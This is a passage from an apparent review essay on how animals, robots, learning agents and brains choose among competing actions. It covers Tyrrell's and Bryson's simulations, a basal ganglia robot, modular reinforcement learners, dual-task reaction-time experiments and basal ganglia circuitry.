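### A simulated animal with many needs

Robots like these had few goals. In a 1993 thesis, Toby Tyrrell created a simulated world in which an animal must balance many goals. It has to drink, eat three types of food, groom, sleep in its den, shelter from heat and cold, and avoid cliffs, herds and two kinds of predator. It also has to find and court mates, and its score is the number of times it mates in its life. It usually misperceives anything that isn't right next to it, unless it stops in the open to look around. The simulation handles learning and navigation, so it mainly tests how well a system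 chooses actions.

Tyrrell tried five methods and recommended his own extension of a robot controller by Rosenblatt and Payton. Every need sends activation through a network towards all the actions that might serve it. The network discards nothing until the end, when it selects the action with the most activation. An action that helps several needs a little can therefore beat one that helps a single need a lot. Tyrrell considered the system nearly optimal.

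Joanna Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* challenged full parallelism with a system called Edmund, which ignores most of its options most of the time. Edmund checks a list of drives in order of priority: flee, mate, go home in the evening, look around for predators, use food and water, sleep. The first drive whose conditions hold performs one short action, and then Edmund starts again from the top of the list. Each drive contains shorter priority lists and some fixed sequences of actions. Going home and looking around each pause for at least five cycles after a turn, so that they don't shut out the drives below them.

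Bryson compared the two in Tyrrell's standard world and his three variants, then made food much scarcer and compared them again. The scores are average matings per lifetime.

| World | Edmund, usual food | Tyrrell's system, usual food | Edmund, scarce food | Tyrrell's system, scarce food |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1: visibility changes | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
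| Variant 2: poorer navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3: more clumsiness, altered energy costs | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund clearly beat Tyrrell's system in three worlds and clearly lost to it in the fourth. Its overall lead was not statistically significant with the usual amount of food, but it was when food was scarce. In the standard world, scarcity lowered the score of Tyrrell's system by 41% and Edmund's by 10%.

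But Bryson had tuned Edmund for the test. She watched the animal die, corrected the causes, and ran 4,400 trials with random settings for six thresholds, which led to a 25% improvement. When Edmund still lost in the third variant, she revised it again. Tyrrell's system ran unchanged. The scoring also favors pursuing a single goal. Bryson's first version did nothing but pursue mates and lived less than half a day on average, yet its score of just over 2 beat Tyrrell's best version of a well-known parallel system by Pattie Maes.

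Tyrrell's "fully parallel" system also ends with a single winner-take-all choice, so the result does not show that central control is better than distributed control. The two systems differ in how early they discard options, and Edmund's success suggests that an animal can discard most of them early without losing much. It also suggests that compromise actions matter little, since Bryson removed the only one Edmund had. Edmund's clearest advantage was that it was easier to design. It took about six days to program and had 26 thresholds, whereas Tyrrell's network had 264 weights. Bryson argues that finding a good design is the main obstacle to intelligence, whether people or evolution do the searching, so a simpler controller is valuable even if a perfect parallel one would outperform it.

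### A robot with a model of the basal ganglia

A central selector played a more definite role in a robot from the University of Sheffield. In *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006) asked whether a simulation of these brain structures could produce sensible behaviour in a mobile robot. They based the task on the behaviour of hungry rats, which first keep close to the walls of an unfamiliar enclosure and later carry food to a corner to eat it.

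The robot was six centimetres wide, with two wheels and a gripper. In a walled arena 55 centimetres square, it had to collect small cylinders, which stood for food, and drop them in a lit corner, which stood for a nest. It had five behaviours: look for a cylinder, pick one up, look for a wall, follow a wall, and deposit a cylinder. All five produced motor commands continuously, and the selector determined how much of each command reached the motors.

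The strength of each demand was a weighted sum. For example, the demand for looking for a cylinder was

0.45 × hunger − 0.06 × fear − 0.12 × cylinder − 0.12 × gripper

where "cylinder" is 1 if the robot detects a cylinder nearby and −1 if it doesn't, and "gripper" is 1 or −1 according to whether the gripper holds something. Hunger and fear range from 0 to 1. With hunger at 1 and fear at 0, the published weights give these values:

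| Situation | Strongest demand | Runner-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open floor, empty gripper | look for a cylinder, 0.69 | pick up, 0.37 |
| Cylinder nearby | pick up, 0.79 | look for a cylinder, 0.45 |
| Cylinder in gripper, no wall nearby | look for a wall, 0.51 | look for a cylinder, 0.45 |
| Cylinder in gripper, wall nearby | follow the wall, 0.51 | look for a cylinder, 0.45 |
| Cylinder in gripper, in a nest corner | deposit, 0.97 | follow the wall, 0.51 |

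These sums produce the whole errand without a stored plan, because each action changes the situation in a way that strengthens the next demand. The result depends a good deal on the weights, which the experimenters adjusted by hand until the robot behaved appropriately.

To pick up a cylinder, the robot has to back away to make room for its arm, and it then loses sight of the cylinder. The demand for picking up falls to 0.37, below the 0.69 for looking for a cylinder, so the robot would abandon the pickup halfway. To prevent this, the pickup behaviour sends a "busy signal" that adds 0.78 to its own demand until the arm is up again.

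In five trials of five minutes each, the robot switched cleanly between behaviours. In 84.4% of about 10,000 competitions, one behaviour got at least 95% of its command through and every other got less than 5%. In 9.7%, the winning behaviour's command got through only partly, and in 5.9% the robot selected nothing and stood still. It never fully selected one behaviour while partly selecting another. On about a tenth of the time steps, it continued with a behaviour whose demand was no longer the strongest. This kind of persistence prevents dithering.

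Then Prescott and colleagues added 0.4 to every demand. This didn't change which demand was strongest, so a rule of picking the largest would have made the same choices as before. But the robot moved slowly and hesitantly, and in five two-minute trials it never completed a foraging sequence. On average, it started looking for a cylinder 14.6 times per trial and started picking one up 14.4 times. It would approach a cylinder, back away, and then drive forward again without lowering its arm, pushing the cylinder along.

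The fault lay in how the selector handled strong competitors. When the cylinder went out of view, the demand to search for one rose, and the selector briefly let both behaviours through. This weakened the selector's feedback to the winning behaviour, the pick-up. The pick-up's timing depended on that feedback, so its clock reset, the busy signal stopped, and searching took over. When the robot found the cylinder again, the same thing happened. The model's cap of 1 on each incoming signal probably made this worse. At full hunger, the extra 0.4 pushes both demands above the cap, which removes the lead that the busy signal is meant to provide.

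Prescott and colleagues see similarities between the breakdown and the behaviour of animals in situations of conflict. Whether or not the comparison holds, the breakdown shows that a central selector doesn't guarantee unified behaviour. All five demands went to one component throughout, but coordination still depended on the demands staying within a range it could handle.

### One learner or four

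People set the weights and priorities in all these systems. Learning systems can set their own, which makes it easier to ask whether one learner should serve all of an animal's needs or each need should have its own learner. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two arrangements in the same simulated body.

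The agent moves around a grid with a different resource concentrated towards each of the four corners. It has four internal levels, such as water and sugar, which start at 0.5, fall steadily and have a target of 5. Standing near one resource raises one level while the other three fall. The agent has a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

One version is a single neural network with about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The other consists of four smaller networks with the same total. Each of the four receives the same information as the single network, but its reward depends on only one of the four levels. The modular agent also has a central part, an arbiter that adds up the networks' values for each move, as in Q-decomposition. The modular agent therefore settles the conflict between needs later, when it chooses a move, instead of inside the reward.

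The single network needed a period of random moves at the start of life to learn well, and longer periods helped it more. The four networks hardly needed one, and with only 1% random moves from the beginning they did as well as or better than the best single networks. This is probably because they make one another explore. When thirst takes the body to water, the network responsible for sugar also learns about that corner, where its own choices would never have taken the body.

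Dulberg and colleagues also tested how the agents handled a fault. From halfway through each agent's life, they held one level at 20, far above its target. Averaged over 50 runs, the single network's control of the other three levels was badly disturbed and didn't clearly recover, while the four networks kept those levels steady.

Part of this second advantage may come from the reward formula. If dᵢ is the distance of a level from its target, the single network's reward is the drop in

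D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

Suppose three levels are on target and one is off by 1. Correcting it lowers D from 1 to 0, a reward of 1. If another level is stuck at 20, 15 away from its target, the same correction lowers D from about 225.002 to 225, a reward of about 0.002. The stuck level therefore leaves the single network with almost no reward for meeting any other need. Each of the separate networks is rewarded for the drop in its own d², which the stuck level doesn't affect. But a single network rewarded for the drop in d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² would also have kept its full reward, so the test doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the number of learners from the effect of how their rewards are combined.

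*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, tested modular agents in a variety of simulated environments. The agents again explored without being made to and coped better when the environment changed. They also kept their needs in balance as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes these advantages to the built-in exploration and to more efficient representations, since each module can focus on what is relevant to its own need.

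### Repeats and limits

Recent work partly supports the modular design. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a controller with separate modules for heading, memory, commands and local movement proposals on a task that combines navigation with avoiding predators. The modular controller had the best average score of the designs tested, including ones that pass everything through a single network. But the experiments used only three and six random starting points. The controller also includes a learned arbiter, which became more decisive with training. According to the paper, decisive allocation of control doesn't ensure that the controller switches at the right moments.

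Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025), in *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, found a smaller advantage for separate learners, which disappeared when they made the problem easier. In their simulated recycling plant, a sorting machine has two settings and a pair of presses has 11 possible actions. Two separate learners choose among 2 and 11 options, while a single learner chooses among all 22 combinations. When the learners could waste turns on impossible actions, such as using a press that was already busy, both designs did badly, but the separate learners did better than the single one. When the program ruled out impossible actions, both designs improved greatly and the single learner finished slightly ahead. A simple hand-written rule beat both designs in each condition.

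The pair also had more training, since each learner got 100,000 steps. The plant is only a loose model of competition for a body, because the sorter and the presses are separate machines that can run at the same time. The experiment does show that splitting control can help just by shortening the list of options, and that other ways of shortening it can make the split unnecessary.

Several needs do not necessarily require several learners. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites the work by Dulberg's group in favour of keeping objectives separate, but points out that a fixed formula can always combine many drives into one number. If a drive's importance varies with circumstances, the agent can take those circumstances into account as part of its situation. A single learner with the right formula and enough experience could therefore,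 in principle, match the modular agent's choices. The experiments measure how quickly and reliably real learners learn to make those choices.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) attempts to prove that a kind of modularity is necessary in some agents. It considers agents that do almost as well as possible on average across a family of tasks, and derives that they must have this modularity in the information they keep when the tests fall into separate blocks. This is a stronger type of result than any robot could provide, but it depends on the structure of the tasks. An agent can also keep its information in modules and still have one component that chooses its actions.

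### Agents built from language models

Some recent agents use language models to run several modules at once. *Project Sid* (2024), which describes simulations of large groups of such agents, reports that the agents sometimes said one thing and did another because their speech and action modules produced outputs independently. Such conflicts quickly become more likely as modules are added. If each module picks one of two plans at random, two modules agree half the time, but five all agree only one time in 16.

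The developers added a "cognitive controller", a module that makes all the high-level decisions from a condensed summary of the agent's state and sends them to the other modules. This is one of the clearest cases of engineers adding a central selector to make an agent coherent. Speaking and acting used different outputs, so the problem was poor coordination rather than scarcity, as with the tray with a hand at each end. A speech module that could read the action module's current plan might also have solved it.

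Language-model agents also work in teams, for example on the code for a shared program. They can use the same tools as human programmers, with each agent editing its own copy and version-control software merging the changes. If two agents have changed the same line, the software reports a conflict, and someone has to settle it. But the software can miss other problems, such as when one agent renames a function while another adds a line that uses the old name. These edits merge because they don't overlap, and the program then fails when it runs. A lead agent that plans everyone's work could prevent this, but so could a shared list of who is changing what, or a set of tests that every change must pass.

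A codebase is a poor stand-in for a body, though. Twenty agents can edit twenty copies of a file at once, compare the results and keep one. They can also undo a bad change a week later. An animal can't copy its legs to test one direction for food and another for safety, and it can't take back a step towards a predator. The agents in a team therefore compete mainly when they merge their work, while an animal's needs compete during the movement itself. Even if teams with a lead agent wrote better software than teams without one, that might be because large programs need planning, which would be little evidence that one body needs one controller.

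## Experiments on doing two tasks at once and on sharing one tool

Engineers know whether a robot they built has a central selector, but psychologists have to infer from behaviour how people are organised. One of their oldest methods is to give someone two simple tasks at almost the same time and measure how long each response takes. If one task uses a hand and the other the voice, competition for a limb can't explain a delay.

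### The psychological refractory period

In a typical experiment, a person presses one of two keys to show whether a tone was high or low, and reads aloud a digit on a screen. The experimenter varies the gap between the tone and the digit from about 50 milliseconds to a second. The response to the tone often takes about the same time whatever the gap, but the response to the digit gets slower as the gap shrinks. This delay is called the psychological refractory period, by loose analogy with nerve cells, which hardly respond for a moment after firing.

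Pashler's *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994) reviews decades of these experiments. Researchers found the delay when people responded with hand and eye, hand and voice, hand and foot, and voice and foot. The delay was often hundreds of milliseconds, even when the tasks were very different, and it also appears in split-brain patients.

Pashler explains the delay by dividing each task into three stages: perceiving the signal, choosing a response and producing it. The first and last stages of one task can overlap with any stage of the other, but only one choice can happen at a time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the stages take 100, 200 and 100 milliseconds in both tasks. The first choice ends 300 milliseconds after the first signal. If the second signal comes 50 milliseconds after the first, the person has perceived it by 150 milliseconds but must wait another 150 to begin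 the second choice.

| Gap between signals (ms) | Wait before the second choice (ms) | Second reaction time (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 150 | 550 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 150 | 50 | 450 |
| 200 or more | 0 | 400 |

In general, if P, C and M are the times for perceiving, choosing and moving, the second reaction time is

RT₂ = max(P₁ + C₁ − gap, P₂) + C₂ + M₂

At short gaps, each millisecond taken off the gap adds a millisecond to the second reaction time. Real data often come close to this.

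### Finding the stage that waits

A delay alone doesn't show which stage causes it, so Pashler lengthens one stage and sees which responses slow down. He compares the bottleneck to a bank's only teller. A customer who fills in a deposit slip slowly loses no time if the teller is still busy with someone else, but a customer who talks to the teller for three extra minutes always leaves three minutes later.

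In the invented example, a dim second signal might take 50 milliseconds longer to perceive. At a gap of 50 milliseconds, this doesn't delay the second response, because the second choice has to wait anyway. At a long gap, it delays the response by the full 50 milliseconds. Several experiments with faint signals found a smaller effect at short gaps, consistent with this pattern. Making the second choice harder should instead add the same delay at every gap. McCann and Johnston made it harder by shuffling which shape went with which key, and the second response slowed by about 60 milliseconds whatever the gap.

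Pashler and Christian tested the final stage by asking people to answer the first signal with either one keypress or three. The longer sequence took about 489 milliseconds more to finish but delayed a spoken second response by only 64 milliseconds, so speech was hardly held up until the keypresses ended. When the second response was a keypress with the other hand, it nearly always came after the sequence had ended, so there can be a separate bottleneck in producing certain movements.

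The bottleneck mostly doesn't affect perception. People could search a display for a green T while choosing a response to a tone, and were almost as accurate as when the tasks didn't overlap. But retrieving a word from memory had to wait, just as choosing a response does. Pashler also mentions informal studies in which silently subtracting sevens interfered dramatically with choosing responses, which suggests that the limit affects thinking as well as reacting.

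This is good evidence for a shared resource that isn't part of the body's surface. It gives some support to the allocation claim, because tasks that use separate effectors still have to take turns. But taking turns doesn't require a central selector. Pashler points out that the bottleneck could be a single mechanism, possibly spread widely across the brain, or could arise because choices in different places inhibit each other. In the second case, arbitration would be distributed, as it is on a car's CAN bus. Whether people also have a process that picks which task goes first is a separate question. *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* looks for ways to distinguish that process from the choice of a response.

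### A rival explanation: eyes, hands and instructions

Meyer and Kieras (1997), in *Precis to A Practical Unified Theory of Cognition and Action*, deny that people have a built-in limit on choosing more than one response at once. Their computer model, EPIC, performs tasks by following rules such as "if an 800 Hz tone has sounded, press with the left index finger". About every 50 milliseconds, the model checks its rules and carries out all those whose conditions hold, so it can choose two responses at once.

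EPIC places its limits closer to the body, in the motor processors. It has one for the eyes, one for the voice and one for both hands, and each prepares one movement at a time. Two keypresses can therefore interfere even when different hands make them, but a keypress and a spoken word need not, because they use different processors.

Meyer and Kieras think people delay the spoken response until after the manual one because of the instructions. Experimenters usually tell people to answer the first signal first. If both choices ran freely, the second response would sometimes be ready before the first, and people would break this rule. In EPIC, executive rules prevent this by holding back the second task until it can safely continue. The model reproduces the observed reaction times well, although nothing in it makes the delay unavoidable.

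Pashler anticipated part of this objection. He describes an experiment in which people were told to give two tasks equal weight, and the signals for the tasks sometimes came at the same moment. Some people grouped their responses, making them almost together. Most made one clearly before the other, as expected if there is a bottleneck, and nobody seemed to work on both choices at half speed. He admits that a single study can't rule out more flexible sharing.

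Pashler's bottleneck in choosing responses could work without a central selector. Meyer and Kieras's theory has no such bottleneck, but it includes executive rules that track both tasks and control when each can proceed, which is much closer to a central selector. Showing that people can make two choices at once therefore wouldn't show that they lack central control.

### What practice changes

If instructions cause the delay, people given different instructions and enough practice should be able to avoid it. In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001) asked eight students to say "one", "two" or "three" to a low, medium or high tone, and to press one of three keys depending on a circle's position. On some trials both signals came at once. The students could respond in either order and earned money for speed on both tasks. Over five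 sessions, they did each task 2,064 times.

A later experiment with 11 new students made the circle task harder by scrambling which position went with which finger. The table compares reaction times, in milliseconds, between trials where both signals came at the same time and blocks containing only one task.

| Task | Together, first session with both | Alone, same session | Together, last session | Alone, last session |
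| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voice, easy version | 725 | 604 | 456 | 445 |
| Hand, easy version | 352 | 306 | 283 | 279 |
| Voice, hard version | 1,178 | 656 | 565 | 469 |
| Hand, hard version | 965 | 673 | 522 | 466 |

In the easy version, after practice, doing both tasks together added only 11 milliseconds to the voice response and 4 to the hand response. Schumacher and colleagues then gave the same students the usual refractory-period instructions, with the tone first and the circle 50 to 1,000 milliseconds later. At the longest gap, the hand response took about as long as it had in the last practice session. At shorter gaps it was much slower, and errors rose from 2.6% to 12%. The return of the delay in practised people is the best evidence that instructions can produce it.

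However, a bottleneck could still be present in the easy version without causing a delay, because the hand response was so quick that its choice might have ended before the voice choice began. For this reason, the hard version used two tasks that took about equally long. The average delay remained large, but it varied greatly between people. Responding to both signals slowed five of the students by an average of 14 milliseconds per response, and four others by 171, compared with single-signal trials in the same blocks.

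Schumacher and colleagues attribute these differences to daring and cautious ways of scheduling the tasks. But people who had more trouble combining the tasks also tended to be slower at each task alone, with a correlation of 0.81. A bottleneck would produce the same pattern if slower people take longer to make each choice, because the other task would then be delayed longer.

Even the delay of 14 milliseconds is compatible with a bottleneck. If practice had shortened each choice to about 30 milliseconds and both were ready to begin at the same time, one response would be delayed by about 30 milliseconds and the other not at all, an average of about 15. *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004) reports significant interference in two experiments that reduced confounding effects present in the earlier work, and concludes that a structural limit remains.

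Ruthruff, Hazeltine and Remington, in *What causes residual dual-task interference after practice?*, reached a different conclusion after moving practised people to a refractory-period test. Some interference remained in all four experiments, but not in the pattern a bottleneck would produce. They suggest that practice can remove the bottleneck and that the remaining interference comes from competition between the codes the two tasks use. *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice* puts more weight on preparation, with practice making people better at loading the instructions for both tasks into working memory before a trial begins.

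The training studies make it hard to defend the idea of a fixed, universal bottleneck, at least for simple tasks that people have repeated thousands of times. They don't show that anyone can combine two unfamiliar tasks without performing worse. An animal that meets a predator while feeding has not practised that combination thousands of times, so the limits on unpractised behaviour may matter more outside the laboratory.

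### Selecting for the sake of action

The psychologists Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann, writing separately in 1987, questioned whether explanations of selection should start from scarce processing. They proposed instead that people select one object from many because an action needs a particular target, an idea called selection for action. A person can see two cups on a table at once, but if the positions of both guide one hand, it will close on the air between them. One position has to control the reach without interference from the other, however much processing power the brain has.

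Meyer and Kieras quote Neumann and Allport in support of EPIC. Neumann found no physiological evidence of a general limit on how much information the brain can take in at once, and pointed to the "immense amount of parallel computation" in an awake brain. Allport complained in 1980 that explanations by limited capacity tend to be circular, because researchers see two tasks interfere, conclude that both need the same general resource, and then use that resource to explain the interference.

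On this view, the limit is like Sherrington's final common path, but one stage earlier. This supports a separate allocation for each effector rather than one for the whole system, since one cup can guide the left hand while another guides the right. The delay between hand and voice responses is harder to explain, because a keypress and a spoken word don't need the same target. A defender of the view has to explain the delay some other way, such as by the instruction to respond in order or the need to stop one action plan from disturbing another.

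The philosopher Wu defends a weak version of the idea, in which people have to attend to what they act on so that it can inform their response. This version is easier to accept than the claim that every limit on attention exists for the sake of action.

*Imagine No Resources* (2026) goes further and tries to explain attention without assuming any limited resource. It proposes that attention amplifies the information a person needs and that the brain then normalises the signals, scaling each one by the activity of the others. In the simplest case, each signal is divided by the total, so two equally strong signals each come out at one half, and four at one quarter. Adding signals therefore weakens each one, even though no store of mental energy has run low.

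*Imagine No Resources* also shows that models with unlimited, limited and fixed capacity can all produce the usual effects of giving people more to do, so slower performance under a heavier load doesn't establish that capacity is limited. A supporter of limited capacity might reply that a total fixed at one is itself a limit, but models with unlimited capacity can produce the same effects. Pashler's method of lengthening particular stages is more informative because its predictions differ by stage, but it can't always distinguish a structural limit from a strategy that people follow consistently. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* still presents both as possible explanations of the refractory period.

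### Tasks that share parts of a network

Responses to different signals can begin to form at the same time. For example, when people classify a letter in the middle of a row, neighbouring letters that call for a different response slow them down, even when they try to ignore those letters. Pashler tentatively explained how this could happen in a system that makes only one choice at a time. If different responses are different patterns of activity in the same group of units, several signals can influence the group at once, but it can settle into only one pattern at a time.

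Jonathan Cohen, Sebastian Musslick and their colleagues have developed a more general theory in which tasks interfere because they share internal representations. In *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (2016), Alon, Cohen and colleagues draw a network as two columns of points, with inputs on the left and outputs on the right. A task is a line from an input to an output. Two tasks interfere if their lines share an input or an output. Tasks with separate inputs and outputs can also interfere if a third line runs from the input of one to the output of the other.

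Suppose someone sees the word "red" printed in green ink and has to say the colour of the ink while pressing a key for the word. The first task links colour to voice, and the second links word to hand. But years of reading have also built a strong link from words to the voice, so the person tends to say "red". The two tasks could be done together without interference only if words had no link to the voice and colours had no link to the hand.

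A few stray links can do a lot of damage because the number of places for them grows so fast. With *k* tasks, each of the *k* inputs could have a link to any of the other *k* − 1 outputs, which makes k(k − 1) possible stray links. If each exists with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that all *k* tasks can run together without interference is

(1 − p)^(k(k − 1))

With *p* at only 5%, two tasks are safe together about 90% of the time, four 54%, six 21%, and ten 1%. Making the network bigger doesn't help if *p* stays the same. A system with ten thousand tasks could still run four randomly chosen ones together only about half the time.

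This calculation covers random combinations of tasks in a random network, but the trade-off is more general. Alon and colleagues prove that the more tasks each input and output takes part in on average, the fewer tasks the network can reliably combine, whatever its architecture. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) also traces the limit to the pattern of connections. Some patterns are much better than others, and Alon and colleagues find that networks with sparse links within any small neighbourhood can do well.

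Brains might have such a limit because sharing makes learning easier. A child who has learned to recognise letters can use that ability to read aloud, copy words and look for a name on a list, without relearning the alphabet for each. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) treats limits on multitasking as one side of a trade-off with easier learning. Under this theory, a network with enough training on two tasks together could develop separate routes for them. That would fit both the near-disappearance of the delay and Ruthruff and colleagues' suggestion that competition between codes remains.

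Pashler objected to an earlier version of this idea, which held that tasks interfere because their contents get mixed up. If that were right, very different tasks should combine easily and similar ones badly. But pressing a key in response to a tone delays naming a digit by hundreds of milliseconds, and in a study by Pashler and O'Brien the delay was about as large for two different tasks as for two of the same kind. A supporter of shared representations can answer that tasks that look different may still overlap in the brain. That is possible, but researchers then need to measure the overlap independently. If they infer it from the interference it is meant to explain, the theory is as circular as the capacity theories Allport criticised.

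Shared representations support the repertoire claim better than the earlier arguments do. A system that uses the same parts for many behaviours can build a large repertoire with fewer parts, but it may be unable to run more than a few of those behaviours at once, even if its body has free limbs. This limit comes from overlap inside the system, so a system with separate parts for every behaviour would not have it. Mutual inhibition could still keep the overlapping tasks from running at the same time without a central selector.

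### Two people holding one handle

The experiments so far test whether one person can control two effectors separately. Kyle Reed, Michael Peshkin and their colleagues instead gave two people one effector. *Initial Studies in Human-Robot-Human Interaction* (2004) describes a crank with two handles, one for each person. The crank can turn only one way at a time, so the partners can't move it in different directions. *Cooperative Physical Human-Human and Human-Robot Interaction* (2012) examines how such pairs work together when they can't see or talk to each other and have only the forces they feel through the object.

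*Social Cognition for Human-Robot Symbiosis* notes in its review of this research that pairs turning a crank together finished significantly faster than individuals. They were faster even though the partners pushed hard against each other, using force that did nothing to turn the crank. Many participants thought their partner was getting in the way, and people generally say they would rather do tasks requiring accuracy alone.

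The partners can push against each other because the crank responds only to the sum of their forces. If one pushes forwards with 10 newtons and the other pushes back with 4, the crank moves as if one person were pushing with 6, just as it would with forces of 20 and 14. The pair can therefore raise or lower their opposing forces without disturbing the crank, which resembles a robot arm's spare freedom. Van der Wel and colleagues found evidence that partners increase their forces to create a channel of communication.

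Forces felt through a shared object are ambiguous, because neither partner can directly feel where they come from. Tatti and Baud-Bovy (2018) studied this in *Force sharing and other collaborative strategies in a dyadic force perception task* by having a machine apply a small third force to an object that two people held. The pair had to identify the direction of that force, although each person felt it mixed with whatever the partner was doing.

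Pairs often divide the work without being told to. According to *Perspectives on human-human sensorimotor interactions for the design of rehabilitation robots*, one partner may specialise in starting a movement while the other stops it, or one may add energy while the other absorbs it. These roles can change during a movement and over an experiment. Researchers don't know whether people choose the roles deliberately or whether the roles result from differences in strength, skill or reaction time.

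In *Replicating Human-Human Physical Interaction*, Reed, Patton and Peshkin (2007) replaced one person with a robot programmed to play one of the usual roles in a fixed way. The remaining participants believed they were working with a human, but they didn't take up the complementary role. The division of labour therefore seems to depend on each partner adjusting to the other.

*Partner-sourced haptic feedback rather than environmental inputs drives coordination improvement* tested this link between partners on a harder task, based on the engineering problem of controlling a ball on a beam. It compared five touch-feedback conditions, including forces from the partner only, from the object only, and none. Feeling forces improved coordination, mainly when the forces came from the partner. Although the partners had equal information and equal leverage, they settled into leader and follower roles,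 which changed during the experiment.

So two controllers can share an effector and produce coordinated action without a third component to choose between them. But the partners have already agreed to reach the same target, and each has a brain that may contain its own central selector. A pair who wanted to turn the crank to different places would be a harder test, and closer to an animal that is both hungry and thirsty when food and water are in different places.

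However, Reed and Peshkin (2008), in *Physical Collaboration of Human-Human and Human-Robot Teams*, found that pairs sharing control this way had no effective joint strategy against brief disturbances. They compare the partners' steady opposing force to a person tensing opposed muscles in one arm, which makes the arm stiffer and harder to knock off course. This stiffness requires no decision, but a sudden knock may be over before two people can coordinate an active response.

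An observer who saw only the crank's movement couldn't tell from any single turn whether one person had pushed with 6 newtons or two people had pushed, one with 10 newtons and the other with 4 in the opposite direction. Measuring the force on each handle distinguishes the two cases. When one person does two tasks, reaction times can show which stage of a task has to wait, but finding out whether a single component makes it wait requires measurements inside the brain.

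## Brain circuits that choose between actions

If vertebrate brains have a central selector, the basal ganglia are the best candidate. Redgrave and colleagues proposed that these structures evolved to settle conflicts between systems in different parts of the brain that need the same muscles, or the same limited memory and attention. Their connections are part of the case for this role. They receive signals from nearly the whole cerebral cortex (the brain's outer layer), from areas involved in emotion and, through a relay called the thalamus, from the brainstem. They send signals back to the cortex and down to the brainstem regions that control movement.

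### How the switch would work

The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire constantly, and their effect is inhibitory. At rest they hold back movement systems in many parts of the brain, so selecting an action means lifting the inhibition on it. In the animal that can feed, drink or escape, the process would go like this:

1. The systems for feeding, drinking and escape each send a command towards the muscles and a copy of it to the striatum, the largest input structure of the basal ganglia.
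2. The output neurons block all three commands.
3. The basal ganglia compare the urgency of the three. Suppose feeding is the most urgent.
4. Neurons in the striatum inhibit the output neurons that were blocking feeding, and the feeding command gets through.
5. The output neurons that block drinking and escape keep firing, or fire faster.

A second input structure, the subthalamic nucleus, works as a brake. It excites the output neurons over a wide area, which strengthens the block on all actions. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that this broad signal arrives just before the narrower one from the striatum. If a feeding animal hears a rustle in the grass, the brake would briefly interrupt the meal and make it easier for the animal to switch to escape.

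The comparison in step 3 needs a common currency. Redgrave and colleagues take one from a model by Koechlin and Burnod, in which the pattern of firing across a group of neurons specifies the command and the total amount of firing gives its importance. Commands to bite and to run would have quite different patterns, but the basal ganglia could still compare their totals. In the monkey's motor cortex, the strength of the combined signal affects when the monkey moves rather than where. This is suggestive, but it concerns only one kind of movement, and a common currency has to work across different kinds.

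### Jamming the switch

Drugs can remove the inhibition that normally holds actions back. Muscimol, which mimics the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, silences the output neurons when injected into a rat's substantia nigra, one of the output structures. These neurons normally inhibit the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that turns the head towards things. With them silenced, the rat can't resist turning towards anything that touches its whiskers and biting it if possible. It keeps responding to repeated touches, which a normal rat soon gets used to. Picrotoxin, which blocks the inhibitory transmitter, has the same effect when injected into the colliculus. Similar treatments make monkeys move their eyes compulsively.

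The basal ganglia can also fail to release any command, and the animal then hardly moves unless a stimulus is especially strong. Redgrave and colleagues interpret the difficulty in moving in Parkinson's disease as this kind of failure. The disease depletes dopamine, a transmitter that also affects how readily animals switch between actions. Treatments that moderately raise dopamine activity tend to make switching easier, and comparable reductions tend to make it harder.

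Rats can lose most of the forebrain, including the cortex, and still eat, groom, mate, turn towards things and defend themselves. Damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these behaviours. So rats can choose between basic activities without the cortex, but they seem to need the basal ganglia.

All this is good evidence that the basal ganglia can permit or block actions. It is weaker evidence that they choose between actions, because they could be carrying out a decision made elsewhere. The rat with the jammed switch also shows that some coordination happens outside the basal ganglia. It can still combine head and mouth movements to catch a moving object, although its output neurons no longer release and block movements in turn. Redgrave and colleagues therefore suggest that the basal ganglia may select an effector, such as the mouth or a leg, while other circuits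 work out how to move it.

### How central the selector is

Redgrave and colleagues expect selection to occur throughout the brain, much of it without a central selector, and don't claim that the basal ganglia have "a monopoly on selection". In their view, the basal ganglia resolve only conflicts between widely separated systems, where directly linking all the competitors would take too much wiring.

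Even within the basal ganglia, control is partly divided. The striatum contains a map of the body, and damage to one part of the map impairs tasks that use the corresponding body part. *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action* (Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) describes separate modules for the forelimb, hindlimb and trunk. It also describes output neurons that inhibit specific movement centres, each of which the circuit can release separately. An animal that walks while chewing may therefore settle the competition between leg movements in one place and the competition between jaw movements in another. Redgrave and colleagues propose a way to keep the results compatible. In their account, three regions of the striatum handle the three levels of their hierarchy of control, from general aims down to muscle activity, and the winner at each level prepares suitable competitors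 at the next. The three regions exist, but this account of how they work together is more speculative.

Redgrave and colleagues also expect the competition inside each region to work by mutual inhibition. The basal ganglia would then be a central selector for the rest of the brain, but would make each selection through distributed arbitration among their own neurons. Whether a brain has a central selector therefore depends partly on the scale at which one describes it. The distinction still matters when the basal ganglia fail. Feeding and drinking can go on competing if they inhibit each other directly, but not if their competition depends on the basal ganglia.

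### A second selector in the brainstem

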